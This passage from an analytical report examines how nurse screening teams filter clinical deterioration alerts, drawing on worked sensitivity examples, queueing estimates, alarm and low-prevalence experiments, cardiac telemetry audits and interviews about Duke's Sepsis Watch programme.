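A phone call to the bedside nurse would provide better information than any of these, because the nurse can look at the patient, but it also causes the interruption that screening is supposed to prevent. If a screener calls about every alert, *a* and *b* are both 100% for interruptions, however good the final decision is. It makes more sense to call only when the chart leaves real doubt.

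When a patient's risk stays high and the software raises a second alert, screeners have another chance to catch a mistake. If they forward 95% of true alerts to bedside staff, they would miss both alerts for only one in 400 such patients. If they also forward 30% of false alarms, bedside staff would get at least one unnecessary call about 51% of patients with two false alarms. Both figures assume that the two decisions are independent, which they rarely will be, because the second screener reads most of the same chart and may also see that a colleague closed the last alert.

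### What bedside staff do with the alerts

So far, the worked example has counted every alert that reaches the bedside as a success. If staff ignore many alerts, screening can remove some true ones and still increase the number of patients treated.

Assume that staff act on 60% of the true alerts when they receive all 20 alerts a day, and on 80% when they receive only the 8 that a screener passes on. Without the screener, staff act on 3 × 60% = 1.8 true alerts a day. With the screener, they act on 3 × 95% × 80% = 2.28. The hospital treats about one more patient every two days, even though the screener lowers sensitivity.

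Screening increases the number of true alerts acted on if *a* × 80% is more than 60%. The general condition is:

*a* > response rate without screening / response rate with screening

Here, the screener must forward more than 60/80, or 75%, of the true alerts. The screener in the worked example is well above this threshold. The strict screener in the table, who forwards 80%, is slightly above it.

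The margin depends on how much the response improves:

| True alerts acted on without screening | True alerts acted on with screening | Share of true alerts the screener must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 33% |
| 60% | 80% | 75% |
| 60% | 65% | 92% |
| 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 60% | 60% | 100%, which is impossible |

If staff already answer nearly every true alert, even a very careful screener can do little for patients, although staff may welcome fewer interruptions. A mediocre screener could help a lot if staff ignore most alerts. The condition doesn't include the number of false alarms passed on, but that number still matters because staff are unlikely to trust screened alerts more if most are still false.

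A higher response rate can also be misleading. Staff may ignore an alert because the chart looks unremarkable, and a screener may discard it for the same reason. If all the true alerts the screener drops are ones that staff would have ignored, staff still act on 1.8 a day, but out of 2.85 instead of 3. The response rate then rises from 60% to 63% without staff behaving any differently. Hospitals should therefore compare the number of true alerts staff act on, not the response rate.

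### Lowering the alert threshold

A screener can't raise sensitivity at a fixed threshold, but the hospital can lower the threshold once it has someone to filter out the extra false alarms. To restore a combined sensitivity of 49% with a screener who passes on 95% of true alerts, the model needs a sensitivity of 49%/0.95, or 51.6%.

The number of extra chart reviews depends on how fast alerts increase as the threshold falls. Pankhurst and colleagues found that ten more percentage points of sensitivity would double the number of NEWS2 alerts. If the same were true here, raising the model's sensitivity from 49% to 51.6% would increase alerts from 20 to about 24 a day, and the screener would pass on about 9. Bedside staff would then have the original sensitivity with fewer than half the original interruptions, while the screener would review about four more charts a day.

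The hospital could go further and accept 40 alerts a day:

| | 20 alerts, no screener | 20 alerts, screened | 24 alerts, screened | 40 alerts, screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts the screener reads a day | 0 | 20 | 24 | 40 |
| Alerts a day at the bedside | 20 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| Positive predictive value at the bedside | 15% | 36% | 32% | 24% |
| Combined sensitivity | 49% | 46.6% | 49% | 56% |

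With 40 alerts, the hospital detects more deteriorating patients than it did without a screener and still interrupts staff less often. This is probably the best argument for a screening team, but it assumes that the screener would judge the additional alerts as accurately as the original ones. Patients just above a lower threshold tend to have milder abnormalities, so a screener will probably discard a larger share of the true alerts among them.

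Hospitals without a screening team face the opposite pressure. Stanford Hospital, which sends alerts directly to nurses and physicians, chose a threshold at which sensitivity and positive predictive value were both about 20%, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. Stanford's model predicts different events from Kaiser's, so their figures aren't comparable. But a fair comparison of hospitals with and without a screening team should allow each its own threshold.

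A better model can improve sensitivity without adding screening work. Kipnis and colleagues compared three scores at the same rate of one alert a day for every 35 patients. Sensitivity was 49% for Kaiser's own model, 44% for a competing statistical score called eCART, and 40% for NEWS. Kaiser's model had the advantage of being tested in the hospitals it was built for, but its nine-point lead over NEWS is almost four times the sensitivity the screener loses in the worked example.

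In *Alert Driven Rescue*, a doctoral thesis supported by Kaiser's research division, Linnen (2018) compared the alert workload from statistical models and point scores. Across five published studies, after adjustment, statistical models generated 5.4 alerts per hospital per day and point scores generated 8.0. Replacing a point score with a statistical model would therefore remove about a third of the alerts without anyone having to review charts. A hospital using a poor point score should probably replace it before hiring people to sort its alerts.

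### Queues and short warnings

Reading a chart takes time, and alerts wait while the screener is busy. A standard formula from queueing theory gives a rough idea of the delay. For one screener who takes alerts in order:

average time from alert to decision = 1 / (reviews possible per hour − alerts arriving per hour)

The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. If an average review takes 20 minutes, a screener can do three an hour:

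| Alerts a day | Share of the time the screener is busy | Average time from alert to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 28 minutes |
| 40 | 56% | 45 minutes |
| 60 | 83% | 2 hours |
| 68 | 94% | 6 hours |

As a screener gets busier, delay grows slowly at first and then very quickly. An hour or two of free time each shift keeps the queue short, so a manager who fills that time by adding another hospital could make delays much longer. Real queues can be worse than the formula implies because alerts may arrive in batches, for example after the morning blood tests. A screener can reduce the harm from delay by reading the highest scores first.

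Sharing a queue also reduces delay. Two screeners who each handle their own 20 alerts a day would finish screening an alert 28 minutes after it arrives, on average. If they worked from a single list of 40, the average would be about 22 minutes. This is one advantage of a remote team that covers many hospitals.

A delay of 28 minutes uses up 4% of a 12-hour warning but 23% of a two-hour warning, so average warning times don't show the effect on patients with the least time. Suppose that half of the true alerts come in the last 12 hours before the event, as Kipnis and colleagues found, and that they are spread evenly over those hours. A 28-minute delay would use up the entire warning for about 2% of true alerts. A two-hour queue would do so for about 8%, which is more than the 5% lost through the screener's mistakes.

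With a shorter warning, delay could turn the gain from screening into a loss. Suppose a model's true alerts all come in the last two hours before the event, again spread evenly. If bedside staff respond immediately, the 28-minute delay makes 23% of the true alerts too late. The screener passes on 95% of the true alerts, but only 73% arrive in time. That is below the break-even share of 75%, so the hospital would do slightly better by sending alerts straight to the bedside. It could also let the highest-scoring alerts bypass the screener, so that only less urgent ones wait.

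### The full balance

In the worked example, the screener spares bedside staff about 12 alerts a day but drops one true alert a week and delays the rest by 28 minutes. The hospital also has to pay the screener.

Screening doesn't necessarily save nursing time overall. Twenty reviews of 20 minutes take 400 minutes a day, so screening saves time only if each of the 12 avoided alerts would have taken staff more than 33 minutes. A rapid response nurse may well spend that long visiting the patient, calling the physician and writing a report, but a bedside nurse who dismisses a pop-up spends only a few seconds. Continuous cover takes even more staff time, because somebody has to be available for 24 hours to do less than seven hours of reviews. That is hard to justify for 700 patients unless the screener has other work. But other work can delay the reviews, and covering more hospitals lengthens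 the queue.

The value of an additional true alert is also uncertain, because staff may already know that the patient is ill. In chart reviews of Kaiser patients with sepsis, Linnen found that the alert often came within hours of admission, during initial treatment. Survivors had often received additional antibiotics before the alert. Such an alert counts as true, but whether the screening team passes it on may make little difference to the patient. Under these assumptions, the extra 0.48 true alerts acted on each day are therefore an upper limit on the number of additional patients who benefit.

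A hospital considering removing its team can use the same condition in reverse. With the team, staff act on 95% × 80%, or 76%, of the model's true alerts. Leaving delay aside, removing the team helps patients only if staff would act on more than 76% of true alerts when all 20 alerts reach them. They might do so in the first few weeks, while the extra alerts are new, and then act on fewer as false alarms accumulate. A short trial without the team could therefore make removal look safer than it is.

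## How reliably people find true alarms among false ones: experiments and audits

A screening team moves false alarms from the ward to the screeners, who then see the same mixture of true and false alerts that led bedside staff to stop answering. The worked example assumed that screeners still pass on 95% of true alerts when 17 of every 20 alerts they read are false, but none of the programme reports includes a measured figure. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory experiments with alarms, radiologists looking for rare cancers, and hospital technicians who watch heart rhythms on screens.

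### Answering alarms that are mostly false

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% took an all-or-none approach.

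Probability matching works badly if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. When 25% of alarms are true, someone who answers a random 25% makes the right decision about 63% of the time and catches only a quarter of the emergencies. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and answering every alarm would catch all the emergencies. A screener who passed on a random 15% of alerts when 15% were true would pass on only 15% of the true ones.

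But screeners can open the chart and check. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how much that matters. Their participants, all students, ran the control room of a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system judged the quality of about six containers a minute. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group, and participants knew the figure for their own group. The table shows what happened in the groups where only 10% were true:

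| Experiment | Participants in all groups | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | Response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | One | Answered about 16% by the second half |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | One | Checked nearly all |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | One | Checked most |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | Two | Ignored most |

In the first experiment, 16 of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less ignored more than 90% of them. This behaviour almost disappeared once people could check the alarms, and it stayed rare when a check took nearly twice as long. It came back when people had a third task to do, though the group whose alarms were true 30% of the time still checked more often than they did anything else. At Kaiser, about 15% of alarms were true, which is between the rates for the two groups.

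These results favour a dedicated team. A screener's main job is to check alerts, as in the second experiment, whereas a ward nurse has several other tasks, as in the fourth. This also fits WellSpan's experience, where the on-site team's results worsened after it took on other duties. A dedicated team also spares ward staff the checking, which can reduce how much other work they complete. Among people whose alarms were true half the time or less, those who could check completed about 61 chemical orders, compared with 75 for those who couldn't.

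The experiments probably make checking look more useful than it is in a hospital. A check in the simulated plant always gave the right answer, while a chart can be incomplete, wrong or ambiguous. The sessions were also short, whereas a screener may read mostly false alerts for years. People also don't always adjust to an alarm's reliability as closely as the students did. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an experiment with road scenes, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable.

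### Missing what is rarely there

A screener who opens every chart can still overlook a patient who is about to deteriorate. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people miss targets much more often when targets are rare. Their observers searched artificial baggage images and, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

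Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, attribute the effect mainly to a change in judgement. People who rarely find a target want more evidence before reporting one and stop looking sooner. Some misses may have a simpler cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get so used to answering "absent" that they do it too quickly.

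Over nine months, Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of 14 breast radiologists at a large academic hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, too little for anyone to notice. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work. They also raised more false alarms (27%, against 20% in routine work), although that difference could be due to chance.

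The sessions differed in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists knew that the later one was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful, if anything, because no patient was at risk. If a screener's performance fell in the same way, the screener would pass on 70% of true alerts instead of 88%, which is below the break-even share of 75% in the worked example.

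A good prediction model reduces this effect by raising the share of true cases among the patients screeners review. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of cases with a target well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. In Kaiser's data, about 1 in 100 ward patients deteriorates on a given day, so a nurse who read every chart would face similar odds. Among patients with alerts, the figure is about 15 in 100. Duke's old early warning score would have helped screeners much less, since an event followed only 2.2% of its alerts at the academic hospital.

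Lowering the alert threshold reduces the protection. In the worked example, going from 20 alerts a day to 40 lowers the share that are true from 15% to about 9%. This is another reason to think the estimated combined sensitivity of 56% is optimistic.

Screeners may also miss unusual kinds of deterioration even if true alerts are fairly common. In a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A screener who sees septic patients every day might be similarly slow to recognise a concealed internal bleed.

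Reading a chart is only partly a visual search, because the screener also has to work out what the numbers and notes mean together. The tendencies to stop early and to demand more evidence probably carry over to chart reading, because they involve judgement more than eyesight, but the size of the effect is much less clear.

### Relying on the score or on a colleague

Knowing the model's score may influence how a screener reads the chart. *The message matters* tested a similar effect with computer-aided detection, software that indicates whether a scan seems to contain a cancer. When the software indicated a cancer, participants reported more cancers that weren't there. Changing the message from "present" to "likely" made no detectable difference to these errors, so more cautious wording may not solve the problem.

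A misleading high score mostly leads a screening team to make an unnecessary call, but a misleading low score, or no alert at all, can do more harm because it reassures people. The alarm system in the plant experiments showed a green light when it detected no fault. When 7% of green lights were wrong, participants in the second experiment checked about 40% of all green lights. Participants in the fourth experiment, who had more to do, checked about 9%. Ward staff who know that a remote team is watching might also take the lack of a call as a sign that their patients are well, although Kaiser's model misses about half of the patients who deteriorate.

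People may also make less effort when they know somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. A screener may assume the bedside nurse will notice a very sick patient, while the nurse assumes the screener would have called. Neither Manzey and colleagues nor Evans and colleagues measured this effect, because each of their participants decided alone.

Even if nobody slackens, adding a second person reduces misses only if either person can act alone. Suppose that two radiologists each miss 30% of cancers, independently of each other. Together they miss 9% if either can call the patient back, but 51% if both have to agree. An alert that has to pass a screener and then a bedside nurse needs both to agree, so having two people check it does not necessarily make it safer. Ward staff can still act on what they see for themselves.

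### Technicians who watch heart rhythms

Hospitals have moved alarms away from the ward before, in cardiac telemetry, where electrodes on a patient's chest send a continuous heart tracing to a screen. According to AHRQ PSNet, some hospitals employ dedicated monitor watchers, who may be nurses or technicians. Some smaller hospitals instead have intensive care nurses watch other wards' screens while caring for their own critically ill patients, which is close to the overloaded condition in the fourth plant experiment.

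The largest audit comes from Cleveland Clinic, which set up an off-site monitoring unit for its main campus and three regional hospitals. Daniel Cantillon and colleagues published the results of its first 13 months in JAMA in 2016. The clinic's own account, Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives*, gives these figures, except for the last row, which follows by subtraction:

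| March 2014 to April 2015 | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients monitored | 99,048 |
| Notifications to 61 nursing units | 410,534 |
| Patients for whom the emergency response team was called | 3,243 |
| Those whose heart rhythm or rate changed in the hour before | 979 |
| Changes the unit detected and reported accurately | 772 |
| Changes it did not detect and report accurately | 207 |

The unit therefore caught 79% of the changes it could have caught. The account doesn't separate the other 21% into changes that nobody saw and calls that were wrong. Cleveland Clinic says the rate later rose to 84%. About 70% of all patients for whom the emergency team was activated had no rhythm or rate change in the preceding hour to report, so the unit gave accurate early warning of this kind for only 24% of them. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* mistakenly gives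 that share as 79%.

The 79% is the combined sensitivity of the technicians and their monitoring equipment for one kind of warning sign, so it isn't directly comparable with the 95% in the worked example. Still, it shows that dedicated staff with good equipment and supervision can miss a substantial share of emergencies even when the sign is on the screen.

Technicians could call the emergency team directly when they thought a patient was in immediate danger. They did so for 105 patients, about two a week, and 27 of those patients went into cardiac arrest. A positive predictive value of 26% is good for such a rare event, and some of the other 78 patients may have avoided an arrest because the team came early. Doctors restarted the circulation of 25 of the 27. Cleveland Clinic compares this 93% with a national survival rate of about 24%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because many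 patients whose hearts start again die before leaving hospital.

The unit's effect on patients is uncertain. There were 126 cardiac arrests in the 13 months before it opened and 122 in the 13 months after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinic also introduced stricter rules about which patients needed telemetry, and the number monitored each week fell by 15.5%. The study therefore doesn't establish that the unit "saves lives", but it suggests that the clinic could monitor fewer patients, and from a distance, without an obvious increase in arrests. Fierce Healthcare's *Off-site cardiac monitoring activates intervention one hour earlier* also overstates the result, because the study counted changes at any point in the hour before the emergency call, and some warnings may have come only minutes ahead.

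The monitoring unit still sent nurses about 1,000 notifications a day, or about 17 to each nursing unit. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* reports that around 42% concerned loose leads and similar interruptions. A technician in another building can only ask the nurse to fix a loose electrode, and the patient is unmonitored until it is fixed.

### How many patients one person can watch

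Central monitoring needs fewer staff because each technician watches more patients. Goldberg and colleagues report that a technician at UCHealth's centre watches up to 42 patients, whereas technicians in individual hospitals previously watched up to 10. They expected better software to raise the limit to 84 within a year. At Cleveland Clinic the limit was 48, according to Medical Xpress' *Study examines use of off-site monitoring of cardiac telemetry and clinical outcomes* (2016). Neither hospital system reports how many emergencies technicians miss at different numbers of patients, so these figures don't establish how many patients a technician can safely watch.

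The number of alarms matters as much as the number of patients. Gross, Dahl and Nielsen, in *Physiologic Monitoring Alarm Load on Medical/Surgical Floors of a Community Hospital*, measured the alarm load at a remote centre that monitored 79 beds at an Arizona hospital in 2009 and 2010. Ward staff didn't hear the alarms. Two experienced nurses at the centre received the most serious ones and decided whether to contact the patient or the ward. The centre received an average of 42 of these serious alarms an hour, almost as many as Kaiser's entire remote team receives in a day.

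Researchers reviewed the recordings of 30 patients and found that 34% of the serious alarms were true. A separate observational study at the same centre found that monitoring caused about 30% of the interruptions to the remote nurses' work. Only 20% of those interruptions were both true and useful, including reminders to put an oxygen device back on. The centre's nurses therefore dealt with a constant stream of alarms that would otherwise have reached the wards. Two of the three authors worked for Philips, which made the monitors, although the findings are unfavourable to the equipment.

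At the same rate, a technician with 42 patients would get about 28 serious alarms an hour, and one with 84 patients would get about 56. The technician with 84 patients would have little more than a minute for each alarm, including any telephone calls. Newer software may well produce fewer alarms, but a hospital would need to measure the rate before it doubled the number of patients per technician.

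Most of the alarms came from a few patients. The median patient had 4.4 serious alarms a day, while the mean was 16.1. Changing the settings for those few patients could therefore help more than hiring another nurse. Gross and colleagues calculated that raising the upper heart rate limit from 120 to 130 beats a minute would remove 52% of the high heart rate alarms. They had not yet established how many patients with real problems the new limit would miss.

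### How far the comparison holds

A rhythm alarm concerns something happening now. A trained technician can often tell a dangerous rhythm from a loose wire by looking at the tracing, but may have only minutes to act. A deterioration alert is a forecast for the next several hours, so the screener has more time, but the judgement is harder because the chart may contain nothing that shows whether the forecast is right.

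Technicians also get clearer feedback than screeners. If a nurse goes to the bed and finds a loose electrode, the technician can learn of it within minutes. A screener who closes an alert at noon may have gone home before the patient deteriorates, and may never find out unless somebody traces the case back.

The heart rhythm studies are therefore more useful as evidence about workload and missed calls than about how well a nurse can recognise a patient who will become ill that night. Kaiser's remote nurses get far fewer alerts than telemetry technicians, so they are less likely to tire from the volume, but they could still become too ready to believe that an alert is false.

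### Safeguards for screeners

Incident reports are a poor way to find dropped alerts, because staff report only the failures they know about. Reading a random sample of discarded alerts isn't much better. The screener in the worked example discards about 4,400 alerts a year, of which 55 are true, so a sample of 100 would contain only one or two mistakes.

Auditors can work more efficiently by starting with every patient who deteriorated and looking back for an alert that a screener closed or passed on late. The hospital already has both sets of records, and software can match them. Cleveland Clinic's audit similarly started from emergency calls and looked at the hour before. This kind of audit misses some errors, because if ward staff notice the patient and prevent the event, the decision to discard the alert will look correct.

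Misses can also be measured by seeding test cases into the normal workload. Evans and colleagues showed that this can work in a busy hospital, since none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. They proposed making it part of routine auditing. The researchers had to do a lot of preparation, including inventing names and histories, and had to keep the cases out of official reports. A hospital could test a screening team by reusing old charts and revealing the test when the screener goes to telephone the ward.

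A hospital would need many seeded cases to judge one screener. Someone who misses 5% of true alerts would miss two or three out of 50 on average, but could easily miss none or five by chance. Seeding cases is also better established as a way to measure performance than as a way to improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known positive cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

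Having a second screener read every chart would double the work. It would take less work to give the second screener only the discarded alerts and let either person decide to call. That would catch some mistakes but also send more false alarms to the ward. The breast screening research suggests this is a reasonable idea, but it didn't test deterioration alerts.

The plant experiments support limits on workload, particularly on unrelated tasks, but they don't show how many charts a nurse can safely review. Hospitals have better evidence on reducing the number of patients they monitor. *Aligning cardiac monitoring with American Heart Association Guidelines* reports on a system of 10 hospitals that changed its electronic ordering to follow national standards for telemetry. Comparing 117,814 hospitalisations before the change with 49,006 after, telemetry use fell significantly and outcomes did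 not change significantly. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites an earlier study of low-risk patients with chest pain, in which telemetry produced 4.7 alarms an hour but changed the treatment of only 0.2% of patients.

Cleveland Clinic used two other safeguards that a screening team could copy. Lead technicians supervised the people watching the screens, and technicians could call the emergency team without going through the ward nurse. Both arrangements worked in practice, but the study didn't compare the unit with and without them. One proposal is to let the highest-scoring alerts bypass the screener so that one person's mistake or a queue couldn't block or delay them, but this would bring back some false alarms.

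Psychologists have tried to reduce misses of rare targets, a problem that *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as particularly stubborn. Evans and colleagues mention that showing people a burst of cases with many targets, before cases where targets are rare, can change their behaviour in the laboratory. Screeners could start a shift with such a burst, drawn from old charts. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports success with motivation and with misleading feedback about performance. Hospitals could reasonably try to motivate their screeners, but deceiving them about their mistakes would make it hard for them to trust any later audit.

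A hospital could test whether screeners rely too much on the score by adapting the design of Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. In that study, breast radiologists assessed mammograms without artificial intelligence and again with it six weeks later. Screeners could likewise read old charts with the score hidden and later with it visible. Because the hospital already knows what happened to those patients, it could check whether seeing the score improved the screeners' decisions overall.

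## Interviews and observation: the nurses who relayed sepsis alerts at Duke

Two groups of researchers studied the calls that nurses at Duke University Hospital made to relay alerts from Sepsis Watch. The person a screener calls is busy, may outrank the screener and can see the patient. The students and radiologists in the earlier experiments worked alone and did not need anyone to agree with their answers.

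### How Sepsis Watch worked

Duke began a six-month pilot of Sepsis Watch in its emergency department on 5 November 2018. The department had about 200 visits a day. Every hour, the model scored each adult's risk of meeting the hospital's sepsis criteria within the next four hours. A separate set of rules checked every five minutes whether a patient already met those criteria. A rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital followed the results on a tablet and handed the tablet to a colleague at the end of each 12-hour shift.

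The app showed each patient as a coloured card. Black meant that the patient met the sepsis criteria, red meant high risk, and orange and yellow meant medium and low risk. In the version that Duke introduced early in 2019, the cards moved between four lists:

| List | Patients on it |
|---|---|
| Triage | Everyone who has just arrived |
| Screened | Those who need no further evaluation for sepsis |
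| Monitoring | Those who need further evaluation |
| Treatment | Those whose physician has confirmed that they need sepsis treatment |

The nurse had instructions to telephone the attending physician, the senior physician responsible for the patient, about every black or red card. Sendak and colleagues describe a clear rule that the nurse could not diagnose or treat sepsis independently. If the physician agreed that the patient needed treatment, the nurse moved the card to the Treatment list, wrote a note in the patient's record and tracked the required tests and drugs for six hours.

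The tracking addressed a known problem with incomplete sepsis care. Sendak and colleagues counted 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the department between March and August 2018. Within three hours, 90% had blood cultures, 77% had a lactate test and 62% had antibiotics, but only 51% had all three.

### A threshold set by one nurse's workload

The team based the alert threshold partly on how much one nurse could handle while also caring for patients around the hospital, and agreed on a maximum of four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders then reviewed 50 high-risk cases, each after a 72-hour delay, to check that the threshold made sense. The threshold was a score of 60%. The positive predictive value at that threshold was 20%, so a score of 60% didn't mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

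The volume was far below the limit of four high-risk alerts an hour, or 96 a day. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and about seven were at high risk, for a total of about 21, or fewer than one an hour. Emergency patients don't arrive evenly, so the nurse probably came closer to the limit at busy times.

If the two groups don't overlap, two-thirds of the patients the nurse had to call about already met the criteria, and the neural network's predictions accounted for the other third. The real number of calls may have been lower, because not all patients met the criteria while in the emergency department. In the six months of baseline data, about 14 patients a day who came through the department met them at some point in their stay, but only about half did so before leaving the department.

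### Relaying before filtering

Duke had a nurse screen the alerts because its earlier pop-up had caused alarm fatigue. But under the pilot's rules, the nurse passed on every high-risk alert. In the worked example's terms, *a* and *b* were both 100%, so the physicians received the same mixture of true and false alerts as the nurse. Instead of seeing a pop-up, they discussed the alert with the nurse, who could choose a better moment to call.

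Chart review wasn't part of the original design either. The nurses started opening the full record before they called so that they could present the whole case and answer questions, and one described this as "due diligence". They didn't use the review to decide whether to call.

Nurses may have informally filtered some alerts anyway. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, found that nurses were uncomfortable assessing high-risk patients with little in their records and often waited for more information before calling. If a patient left the department or started treatment in the meantime, the nurse might never have called about them.

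After these interviews, Duke introduced deliberate filtering, so nurses no longer had to call if physicians had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. This removes calls that give physicians no new information. But alerts about septic patients already on antibiotics count as true alerts, so leaving them out can lower the positive predictive value, the usual measure of the programme, even though each remaining call is more likely to be useful. The change also risks leaving a physician who has ruled out sepsis too early without a call that might prompt a second look.

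### The interview study and the ethnography

Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019 and sorted the responses into themes. The interviews averaged 35 minutes. Department leaders had invited the participants. Four of the participants had helped to develop the programme, and several of the researchers had also worked on it. The participants therefore had some reason to be polite, which makes the physicians' complaints more informative than the nurses' praise.

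The other study is an ethnography by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, based on watching people at work as well as interviewing them. It is presented in *Repairing Innovation*, a report from Data & Society, a research institute in New York. Sendak and colleagues report that the fieldwork consisted of 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators and more than 30 hours of observation. Elish had independent funding, but she also co-authored the Duke team's own papers.

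Both studies are useful for finding problems the designers had not expected, but they can't establish how common those problems were. Both also took place at one hospital, where the staff had helped build the system.

The Duke interviews also provide little information about the emergency department's bedside nurses, who gave the antibiotics and took some of the calls. Duke University's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, the registry entry for the programme's clinical study, lists these nurses among the people to interview, but Sandhu and colleagues interviewed none of them. The Kaiser nurse who told his union's magazine about time lost to false alerts was a rapid response nurse, so his account doesn't provide a bedside nurse's view either. The interviews can't show whether bedside nurses see remote screening as help, surveillance or one more phone call.

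### How nurses made the calls welcome

Before Sepsis Watch, the rapid response nurses had little contact with emergency physicians. The new workflow reversed the usual chain of command, since a nurse now raised a possible diagnosis with a senior physician. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) quotes one nurse whose first reaction was "Are you kidding me?" In the four weeks before the launch, the project team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the two groups. Head nurses held pizza parties to win over their own colleagues.

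The nurses then worked out how to make calls that physicians would listen to. They avoided shift changes and grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call. Some began by asking whether it was a good time. Others mentioned a detail from the chart early on, such as the patient's cough or a lactate test the physician had already ordered, to show that this was not a cold call. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes nurses asking physicians how they were to gauge their mood.

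Sandhu and colleagues report that the nurses grouped their calls by area. This is more plausible than Hao's report that they decided to make only one call a day about several patients. One call a day can't have been the general practice if the programme worked as designed, because the model predicted sepsis within four hours and the first treatment deadline came after three hours.

In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, a nurse who helped to introduce the system, recalls that physicians asked why the software had flagged a patient. She had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm". A nurse could describe the patient's abnormal results but couldn't know whether they had produced the high score.

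Elish and Watkins call this "repair work". A new system disrupts the way people normally deal with each other, and somebody has to restore working relationships before the system is useful. Rapid response nurses did most of this work at Duke. Data & Society describes such work as often hidden and undervalued, and the project's own accounts give some support to that description. Sendak and colleagues estimate that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, but they don't say how much of it nurses spent reading charts, waiting for physicians to answer or smoothing over awkward calls. Nurses also used a standard paper form to make up for gaps in the app. The second version of the app took over some of the form's functions. For example, it allowed comments on every patient and showed which treatments a physician had ordered but nobody had yet given.

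Although the role meant extra work, many of the nurses took pride in it and enjoyed the investigation. One said it let her "use my mind in a different way" and preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on the ward, which someone still had to do. Bailey (2020) gives a bleaker account of a kidney injury algorithm at two English hospitals, where coordinating the work around the algorithm could obscure the work of caring for patients.

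### Why physicians found many calls redundant

Physicians preferred calls to pop-ups, which they were more likely to ignore. A call got their attention immediately and, in their view, caused less alarm fatigue. But calls still interrupted them, and one physician complained that every call was "completely disruptive to workflow", especially when it brought no new information.

Emergency physicians look for sepsis all the time, so a call was useful only if it came before the physician had diagnosed sepsis and ordered the treatments. It also had to come after the physician had examined the patient, because until then there was little to discuss. The median patient who developed sepsis in the department met the criteria less than two hours after arriving, so the useful period could be short.

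The design of the model made the problem worse. One physician said that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. This may be an exaggeration, but it is plausible because the model's inputs included physicians' own actions, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate, which had improved its predictions. A physician who suspects an infection and orders tests can therefore raise the patient's score. The nurse then calls about a risk the physician already suspected, so the physician learns little even if the prediction is correct.

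Physicians also noticed the model's errors. One said at least two patients had gone to intensive care without any call, and many of the false alarms were for patients with flare-ups of chronic lung disease. Rapid response nurses were more positive about the model's accuracy. They had seen patients from the Sepsis Watch list arrive in their own intensive care unit, and the project team sent them data on the programme's success. Several physicians asked for similar feedback, including cases they had missed and the model had caught.

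Even a redundant call could change what physicians did. Some paid closer attention to a patient or ordered tests sooner even though they didn't trust the alert. One described imagining the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs looking down and waiting for them to call. The programme may have worked partly by reminding physicians about sepsis. Elish and Watkins raised this possibility themselves, according to *Repairing Innovation*, Royer's (2020) summary of the ethnography for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. If they are right, regular reminder calls might bring some of the benefit without a neural network, though physicians might get used to them.

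### Who decided when nurse and physician disagreed

The physician had the final say on treatment. If the physician said that the patient didn't need sepsis treatment, the nurse moved the patient's card to the Screened list. One nurse explained that she wouldn't argue, because the physician knew the patient and she was "looking at a computer screen". This is a reasonable division of authority when only the physician has examined the patient, but it also means that the nurse's second opinion had little influence when the physician might be wrong.

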